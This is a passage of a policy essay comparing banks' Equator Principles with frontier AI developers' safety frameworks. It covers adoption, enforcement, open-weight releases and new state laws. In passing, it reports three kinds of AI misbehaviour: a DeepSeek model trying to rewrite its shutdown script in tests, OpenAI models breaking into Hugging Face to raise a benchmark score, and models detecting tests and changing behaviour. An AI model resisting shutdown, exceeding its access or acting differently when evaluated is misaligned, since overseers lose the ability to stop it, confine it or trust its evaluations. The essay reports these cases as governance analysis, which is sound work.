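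If the bank leaves but keeps the checks, it still pays US$14 million a year for them. Suppose its chance of facing a campaign is now 4%, compared with 2% for a member and 10% for a bank with no checks. Its expected campaign losses are then US$18 million lower than without checks, so keeping them leaves it US$4 million better off. Its best choice is to drop the membership and keep the checks, even if nobody at the bank cares about protecting rivers. If outsiders trust its private checks less and the chance is 6%, the checks save only US$12 million, and the bank does better to abandon them. A bank can therefore keep its procedures for a while after leaving without having internalised them.

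The sceptical account predicted that banks would easily give up an empty promise and that their lending would not change. Nobody can see whether their lending changed. Banks threatened to leave the alliance over enforcement in 2022 and later voted by a large majority to make its rules optional. They would have had less reason to do either if the rules could never have constrained them, which is some evidence that the alliance's promises were not empty from the start. However, the banks may have worried mainly about being sued for missing a published target, which they could have feared even if they never intended to meet it.

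The self-interest account best predicted who would leave and roughly when, although it did not predict that the four banks would leave the milder code first. The socialisation account may still be right that the code's norms persist inside the banks. The test would be whether one of the four still insists on the second lining when it finances a category A mine with no signatory in the syndicate, in a country with weak environmental law and no campaigners nearby. If it does, its staff have probably come to regard the lining as part of a sound loan.

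## How far frontier AI safety commitments can be expected to spread

The Equator Principles have been gaining and losing signatories for more than twenty years, while developers of the most capable AI systems have published comparable commitments only since 2023. Any forecast of how far these will spread therefore has to rely on a short record and on a judgment about whether the pressures that led banks to sign also act on AI developers.

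### Signing and publishing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that developers should set thresholds, stating in advance which abilities would call for stronger protection. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind that September. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, had already made a broader set of commitments to the White House in July. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight more followed in September and Apple in July 2024. These companies promised to test their models, protect them from theft and help users recognise AI-generated images, but they did not promise to set thresholds.

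In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks. Besides the large American developers, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Eight of the ten founders of the Equator Principles were European, so the AI commitments started with a wider spread of countries.

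Four more companies had joined by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed six signatories without a framework: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices.

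Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also count twelve companies in the *International AI Safety Report*, but their figure covers those that published or updated a framework during 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, 2026). That brings the total to at least thirteen.

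The most important developers that still haven't published a full safety framework are probably Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) told all three, and DeepSeek, to publish one. Only DeepSeek is known to have done so since.

### Pressure from campaigners

Citigroup had reason to fear a campaign because it had millions of household customers, and the best-known AI developers have many more. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Campaigners can also cite grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Its panel of experts grades nine developers twice a year. In July 2026 Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

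These grades give a developer only a weak reason to publish a framework. In the part of the index that covers frameworks, xAI got a D with a framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- without one.

The harm is also harder to show. Milieudefensie could tell ABN Amro's customers about a river full of mine waste. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, and anger about such deaths could drive users away from a developer. But the frameworks mostly address other dangers, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and a campaigner who criticizes a developer for having no framework usually has to describe a disaster that has not happened.

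A company's exposure to the public has so far been a poor predictor of whether it has published a safety framework. Magic, a small developer of coding models, has published one, while Alibaba, which has a huge consumer business, had not done so by July. However, most of Alibaba's customers are in China, where independent campaign groups have little room to organise.

### Many texts and no IFC

The banks could borrow the IFC's standards, but AI developers had no such text in 2023, and each wrote its own framework. These frameworks differ considerably. METR found measures to prevent misuse of released models in all twelve, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only nine companies had a safety framework if the term requires a developer to state what it will do at set thresholds.

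Companies have therefore adopted safety frameworks faster than they have adopted each other's good practices. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the twelve frameworks and estimated that a company that copied every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median. If the companies had adopted a common text, late adopters would have received those practices with it.

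Public bodies have since begun to write rules and guidance. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and California has a law that sets out what a framework must describe. In China, TC260, a national standards committee, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September, the third edition in three years, after working on it with companies and research institutes. Chinese authorities have also started building a safety benchmark for AI models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

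DeepSeek's policy is the closest parallel to the banks' use of IFC standards. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company refers to categories of "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from a framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. But developers elsewhere use different texts, and none of the organisations that produced them is also a business partner, as the IFC was for the banks.

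### Who could refuse to deal with a developer?

AI developers do not depend on one another the way banks in a lending syndicate do. If Alibaba has no framework, Anthropic does not have to run Alibaba's safety tests or share a loan with it. Lending partners had a modest measured effect on banks, and there is no obvious channel for even that much influence among AI developers. Any such dependence has to be on suppliers, customers, investors, insurers or governments.

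A cloud provider could act somewhat like a lead arranger by hosting only models whose developers have adopted a framework. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell their own models, so competition law would probably restrain them from adopting such a rule jointly, as it restrains banks. A developer with its own data centres could also ignore the rule.

Large customers can spread a standard. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Ten had no documented safety framework, but only five had no documented compliance standard, such as the information-security certificates that business customers often ask for. A company that buys an agent wants its own data kept safe, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic that would mostly harm other people.

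Insurers would share an interest in avoiding disasters if they had to pay for them, but the evidence on whether they will is mixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites one news report that insurers were retreating from AI cover as the risk of multibillion-dollar claims grew, and another that some were trying to make AI safer to avoid large payouts. An insurer that refuses to cover AI cannot make cover conditional on a framework. The same study lists a 2023 statement on responsible AI from the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, but an investor's published expectation is much weaker than a lender's condition.

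American nuclear power is an example of stronger dependence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. Membership is closely linked to the industry's mutual insurer. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the government regulator. The operators accepted such discipline because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share a reputation in the same way, but they have no mutual insurer, and most countries have no AI regulator with comparable powers.

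Government buyers have so far put conflicting pressures on developers. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The US Commerce Department ordered another Anthropic model suspended within days of its release in June 2026, citing national security. A developer could conclude from these cases that the government can seriously harm it, but not that publishing a safety framework would protect it.

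### The threat of law

Legislators have given developers a clearer reason to act. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that American developers made their first voluntary commitments after several hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. The companies said they intended to keep those commitments until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, five large developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

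As with the Equator Principles, the hope of preventing a law gives later developers little reason to join. Once a law requires a framework, every developer it covers has a reason to adopt one. Adoption may then rise quickly, as it did in Taiwan after the government encouraged banks to sign, but the rise would be little evidence of what developers would do without government pressure.

Lawsuits could have a similar effect without new legislation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts can use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. If most developers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that skips the test will find that decision harder to defend after an attack. Each new adopter would then slightly increase the legal risk for companies that don't adopt. *A Framework for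 the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes rewarding developers that opt in to private certification by protecting them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

Mistral's ranking is a reason not to expect too much from legal pressure alone. The company came last in the 2026 index even though it is based in the European Union, which has done more than most governments to regulate AI.

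### Lessons from older private rules

*Governing AI through ethical standards* (Auld, Casovan and colleagues, 2022) compares AI ethics standards with earlier private rules, especially in sustainability. It describes three ways companies and campaigners use such rules to influence governments. Some try to "oppose and fend off" legislation by showing that it is unnecessary. Others "engage and push", using private standards to press governments to adopt particular rules. A third group tries to "lead and inspire" by giving governments a working model that changes their idea of what regulation could do.

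The study concluded that "engage and push" was the dominant approach in AI. The Responsible AI Institute, in a summary, gives its own certification programme as an example. Two of the study's four authors worked at the institute, so they had an interest in presenting such programmes as a route to public rules.

The study appeared before the first frontier safety framework and dealt with ethics standards in general, but it has held up fairly well. Private frameworks came first, and European and Californian officials later wrote versions of them into public rules, a pattern close to "lead and inspire". The study also predicted that private AI rules would keep multiplying, because demand for rules would grow, failures would draw attention, and countries and industries would want their own versions. Thirteen separate frameworks and at least three public texts fit that forecast. The Equator Principles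 developed differently, since banks that joined accepted one text and appeared on one list.

Scholars disagree about which precedent is best. Matus and Veale (2022), in *Certification Systems for Machine Learning*, argue that certification should build on sustainability schemes instead of the bodies that set networking standards. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more hopeful about private standards and draw on their success with earlier digital technologies. Sustainability schemes seem the better guide for severe risks, because a model without a safety framework still works well for its buyers, whereas a device that ignores a networking standard may not connect to anything, which hurts its maker at once.

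### Which firms are critical

Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third was hard to apply to banks, and it is even less informative for AI developers. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories (60%) had published a framework by December 2025. Counting DeepSeek, six of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (67%) have one. Adding the main Chinese developers that did not sign at Seoul to the signatories brings the total to 27 and lowers the share to about 48%. All three figures are above a third, yet Alibaba and Mistral still had no framework when the index last graded them. In a group this small, a few firms acting independently can also change the share substantially.

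The adoption rate is less useful to know than which firms are critical, meaning that their absence would compromise the norm's aim. Suppose six of 30 developers have models that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. If only the other 24 adopt frameworks, adoption reaches 80% and the danger is unchanged, whereas if only the six adopt and follow them, adoption is 20% and most of the danger is covered. If just five of the six adopt, a terrorist they turn away can go to the sixth.

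One AI developer that doesn't adopt safety commitments can undo much more of their benefit than one bank that doesn't adopt the Equator Principles. If a bank insists on a second lining under a waste dam in Peru, the people downstream are safer even if another bank finances a worse mine in Indonesia. Partial adoption still has some value in AI, since a nonparticipating developer's model might be less capable or harder to obtain, and a delay gives others time to prepare.

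The critical group also grows. Ball estimates that better algorithms and cheaper computing cut the cost of a given capability to about a tenth within roughly a year. A developer that is too weak to matter today may have a dangerous model next year, so the norm has to spread at least as fast as the capability. Ball expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest. This is plausible for companies that want the same customers and investors as the leaders, but less so for those that compete by offering fewer restrictions.

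### Chinese and open-weight developers

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and for only nine at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The figure probably understates how often these companies now publish results, because it counts every release equally and includes years when hardly anyone published them. The companies may also have tested models privately, but outsiders have had very little to check.

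Open weights create a separate problem because many safety measures assume the developer still controls the model (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this with downloaded copies, and other people can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Release is also irreversible, so if a developer adopts a safety framework in 2027, the models it released without one in 2026 remain available. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that open-weight developers act on earlier warning signs than closed-model developers do.

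A strict framework is a greater burden on such developers, because it can require them not to release a model's weights at all. It also has to compete with their older norm of releasing weights openly, which has persuasive advocates. Open weights let researchers inspect a model, let hospitals keep their data on their own machines, and reduce dependence on a few rich companies.

DeepSeek's policy is meant to keep both. It sorts models into three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An L1 model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in that area, and DeepSeek can release it after ordinary safety checks. An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. It needs protective measures and approval from an ethics committee. An L3 model matches the best closed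 models, and DeepSeek will release its weights only if an assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety. Before releasing any weights, the company is to test the model without the filters that run on its own servers.

The tiers depend on what other developers do. Suppose a DeepSeek model is in L2 because it is better at cyberattacks than any open-weight rival. If Alibaba then releases the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. This is partly reasonable, since withholding a model protects few people if a better one is already available. But it also lets the least cautious capable developer lower the requirements for DeepSeek and anyone who copies its policy.

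It is unclear what led DeepSeek to publish its policy. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, mentions the policy alongside safety announcements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in November. A company would probably need more than a few weeks to write a policy and set up a committee, so these events may have affected the timing more than the decision.

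There are signs of a wider professional community like the one that formed around the banks' code. Z.ai and Concordia AI co-wrote the open-weight framework, although the framework is general guidance and does not commit Z.ai to anything. Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which calls for ways to check and compare safety commitments. Its co-lead, Zeng Yi, also sat on the panel for the Future of Life Institute's index. The contributors did not speak for their employers, so their involvement is stronger evidence that people in these companies know the norm than that the companies accept it.

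### Two forecasts

The case for optimism is that there are few critical developers and most already have a framework. Adoption also held up after President Trump revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements in January 2025, and twelve frameworks were in place by the end of that year. DeepSeek has since shown that a Chinese open-weight developer can adopt one too. Public texts are available in several jurisdictions, and legal duties are replacing some of the weak private incentives. If Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral follow, nearly all of today's leading developers will have made some public promise about severe risks.

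Even if all of this is true, the promise may be getting weaker as it spreads. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and an updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that the company cited collective action problems, meaning that a developer that stops alone is at a disadvantage while its rivals continue. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

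The number of safety frameworks will probably keep rising, mainly because of law and official encouragement, and most leading developers are likely to have one within a few years. But there is much less reason to expect the strictest terms to spread. The Equator Principles gave signatories a common minimum that no member could lower by itself, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own framework at any time. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and four more from February to May 2026.

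Frequent revision of a safety framework could mean that a company is learning or that it is weakening its commitments. To tell which, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes coding each revision as stricter or looser and comparing its date with those of safety incidents and competitive events. If developers mostly loosen their frameworks soon after a rival releases a stronger model, competition is spreading weaker terms from one company to the next. If they tighten them after incidents, and their rivals then do the same, the safety norm is spreading.

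## How far frontier AI safety commitments can be expected to bind

When a bank signs the Equator Principles, it mostly promises to impose conditions on its borrowers. A mining company, for example, might have to line its waste dam and resettle displaced families, and the loan agreement lets the lenders act if it does not. Under a frontier AI safety framework, the developer is in the position of both lender and borrower. It writes the conditions, pays to meet them, judges whether it has met them and can change them.

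### Lender and borrower in one company

| | Equator Principles | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly the client | The developer |
| Who can enforce it in court | The lenders, against the client; nobody, against the bank | Nobody, unless a law provides for it |
| Who checks | A consultant for the riskiest projects, and a reviewer of the bank every three years | The developer and any outsiders it invites |
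| Cost at its worst | The bank gives up a loan | The developer delays or withholds its main product |
| What a rival gains by ignoring the rule | That loan | Customers, and perhaps a lead in research |

The two differ most in how much compliance costs. A bank that turns down our copper mine loses about US$5 million, based on the average revenue per project calculated earlier, and it still has its other loans. Suppose a developer expects its next model to bring in an extra US$1 billion a month and is three months ahead of its closest rival. If its framework calls for safeguards that take another six weeks to build, the developer loses US$1.5 billion and its lead shrinks by half. If they take six months, it loses US$6 billion, and the rival has the better model for the last three of those months.

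A developer that carries on while a rival waits might gain more than sales. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the competing developers, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced much faster since the summer mainly because models now help to build their successors. If he is right, the developer that carries on may widen its lead automatically. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be better off if they all slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do.

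Outside checks are also harder to do well on an AI model than on a waste dam, which behaves the same whether or not a consultant is inspecting it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent AI models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not solve the problem.

In one respect, though, a developer is better placed than a bank to enforce its commitments. Lenders hesitate to enforce a covenant on a half-built mine because they want the mine finished, but a developer that wants to hold back a model needs no client's consent or court order. A safety framework can therefore be very effective while the company's leaders support it, but may have very little effect once they no longer do.

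### What sixteen companies could show

Wang and colleagues examined what all 16 signatories had done about the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as closely as possible to the original text. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76% before discussing the rest, and they attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

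The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. But Inflection, which signed with the first group and did not belong to the forum, scored 37%. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being a large frontier developer or belonging to an association that helps its members comply.

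Scores varied even more by topic. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies did best on helping users recognise AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had little or nothing to do.

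These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without the researchers finding any evidence of it. This matters most for the security of model weights, where companies have good reason to keep their methods secret. They have less reason to hide schemes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, because these work better when people know about them. The average score for such schemes was still only 34%, and the half of companies that scored zero probably had none.

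The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study does not compare companies' behaviour before and after they signed. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done, especially what they changed.

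The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and more directly addresses whether developers keep to their frameworks. As the previous section described, it found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares voluntary commitments by AI developers with five other arrangements, including the European Union's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, and describes the voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six.

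Under one of its tests, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens, holding somebody to account requires information about their conduct, a body that can make them justify it, and the power to impose consequences. The American medical device regulator has all three, since it reviews devices before sale, questions manufacturers in public and can order a recall. A developer that publishes test results under its own framework supplies some of the information, but nobody can make it answer questions or withdraw a model. The comparison is one analyst's judgment, though this part would be hard to dispute.

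### Promises kept, loosened and exceeded

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause works much like the "justified deviation" in the Equator Principles, since the company that would profit from an exception also decides whether to grant it. The duty to announce the change still has some value, because it makes a developer that lowers its standards easier to criticise.

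A month later Anthropic kept a costly promise. Its policy required stricter safeguards for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The company's tests could not establish whether its new models had crossed that threshold, but it activated the safeguards anyway. In its review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the rule led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions and answers. It also says the safeguards were affordable, so this case does not show what the company would have done if they had threatened its business.

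According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. It changed that commitment before it was tested. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen".

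This argument differs from the commercial claim that a company cannot afford to stop, though a company that would lose money by pausing has reason to find the argument persuasive. The argument's strength depends on what rivals would do during the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading developer speeds up its rivals by showing them what is possible, its pause should slow them down a little and so reduce the harm described in the policy. The effect would be small if rivals are only weeks behind and working independently.

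Another reason for the change was that some of the old requirements may have been impossible to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible. The company could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose. It now also has to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a plan of safety goals against which it will grade itself, though it says these are "not hard commitments". Like several revisions of the Equator Principles, the change requires more disclosure but leaves the company free to decide what to do.

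Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without regulation. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both later slowed down, at least briefly. OpenAI's pause was a reaction to an accident. In July 2026 its head, Sam Altman, said the company had been forced to pause training after its models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test.

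Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment projects. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that six weeks is a lot when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

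In February Anthropic gave up a promise to pause, and nine months later it voluntarily held back its next model. This is the reverse of decoupling, since the company acted more cautiously after loosening its rule. Holding back the model is an encouraging sign of Anthropic's intentions in November 2026, but it gives outsiders little to rely on. Anthropic was meeting a standard that, in Amodei's words, it had "recently decided" on, and it can just as easily decide on another. In September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that ad hoc decisions to slow down are only a first step.

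In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's, so that they can verify whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Such evaluators had started work by late November. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, but their position is weaker, because Anthropic invited them and could presumably end their access, while a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. Even so, an evaluator who sees training as it happens can notice a broken promise that never appears in a published report, which reviewers of the Equator Principles usually cannot do from a sample of files.

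Employees may also press a developer to keep its commitments. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote, and Amodei's strategy depends on its being true. But the mechanism is plausible, because a small number of researchers can choose between a few employers, and those who joined for a safety practice would notice if it disappeared. Bankers who cared about the Equator Principles had much less of this power, since their work brought in only a small part of their bank's income.

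### From promise to legal duty

Several governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. A developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to US$1 million for each violation.

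New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach US$1 million for a first violation. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that from 2028 the Illinois law will require large developers to have an annual independent audit, which no other state required when SB 315 was signed.

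These laws fill some of the gaps in the earlier comparison. Somebody can now take a developer to court for breaking its own framework, and in Illinois someone besides the developer will also have to check whether it complies. But the fines are small compared with the highest costs of complying. In the example above, a six-week delay cost the developer US$1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation in California. A developer that considered only the fine would release the model. Developers would worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit, or about how a jury would view the violation if the model later helped to cause a disaster.

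The larger limitation is that a duty to publish a framework and follow it does not require a developer to meet a given standard. Suppose one developer commits in its published framework not to release a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, while another commits only to "consider additional safeguards" for such a model. If both release such a model, only the first has violated its framework, so the attorney general can sue only that developer for failing to comply. A law of this kind can therefore make strict promises riskier than vague ones. The Equator Principles avoid this problem by referring to the IFC's standards, which set out what a project must achieve and which no bank can rewrite.

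Developers have already separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May that explains how the company meets California's act and the European code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages severe risks, and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's February policy likewise leaves legal requirements to separate compliance documents. This separation is sensible because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, but it also lets a company treat only the narrower document as legally binding and keep revising the broader one as it likes. The law still constrains the broader document somewhat, because California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks.

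The European Union comes closer to setting a standard. Its code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A regulator can therefore find a developer's safety framework inadequate even if the developer has followed it fully. The code also expects developers to set an acceptable level of risk in advance and not to proceed above it. Developers choose that level themselves, so how much it constrains them depends largely on whether the regulator will reject a level it considers too lenient.

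If the Illinois auditors check only whether a company has followed its own framework, they may change as little as the certifiers of chemical companies' management systems did. Amodei's proposals for federal law go further, combining risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with limits on how fast developers may use AI to improve AI. Those legal limits would hold every developer they cover to the same standard, however modest that developer's own promises were.

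### Did the frameworks help the law or delay it?

Anthropic claims some credit for these laws. In its February review, it argues that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, and that the principles behind these policies informed the rules in California, New York and Europe. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but GovAI also describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. The content of the laws also supports the account, since they require roughly what leading developers were already publishing. This made it harder for those companies to object that the rules were impossible to follow.

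If state AI laws resemble the companies' frameworks because legislators started from what companies had already agreed to do, the frameworks may have helped the laws to pass but also kept them mild. The chemical industry's code left companies to choose their own targets, and state AI laws now do much the same. However, Illinois's audits and New York's 72-hour deadline go beyond California's requirements, so the first law did not stop other states from requiring more.

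There is better evidence at the federal level that promises have taken the place of law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it asks developers to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee them all. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

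On paper, this is more checking than any bank accepts under the Equator Principles. But the auditors report inside the company, to the directors' committee. As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not require the company to publish the auditors' findings and sets no penalty for ignoring them. The accord was also useful to people who did not want a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

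None of this shows that there would have been a stricter federal law without the accord. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation before the companies signed and that Republicans in Congress had done little to limit AI development. The accord may have been as much as this White House was prepared to ask for. To argue that voluntary promises delayed a stricter law, one would have to find legislators who wanted to act but held back because of them.

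That will be easier to look for from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and their leaders say they want an AI bill. The accord says it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. If the six companies support a bill that makes outside audits compulsory, their voluntary promises will have helped prepare for binding rules. If they tell Congress that the accord already deals with the problem, they will be using it to avoid such rules, much as the International Chamber of Commerce did with voluntary guidelines in the 1970s.
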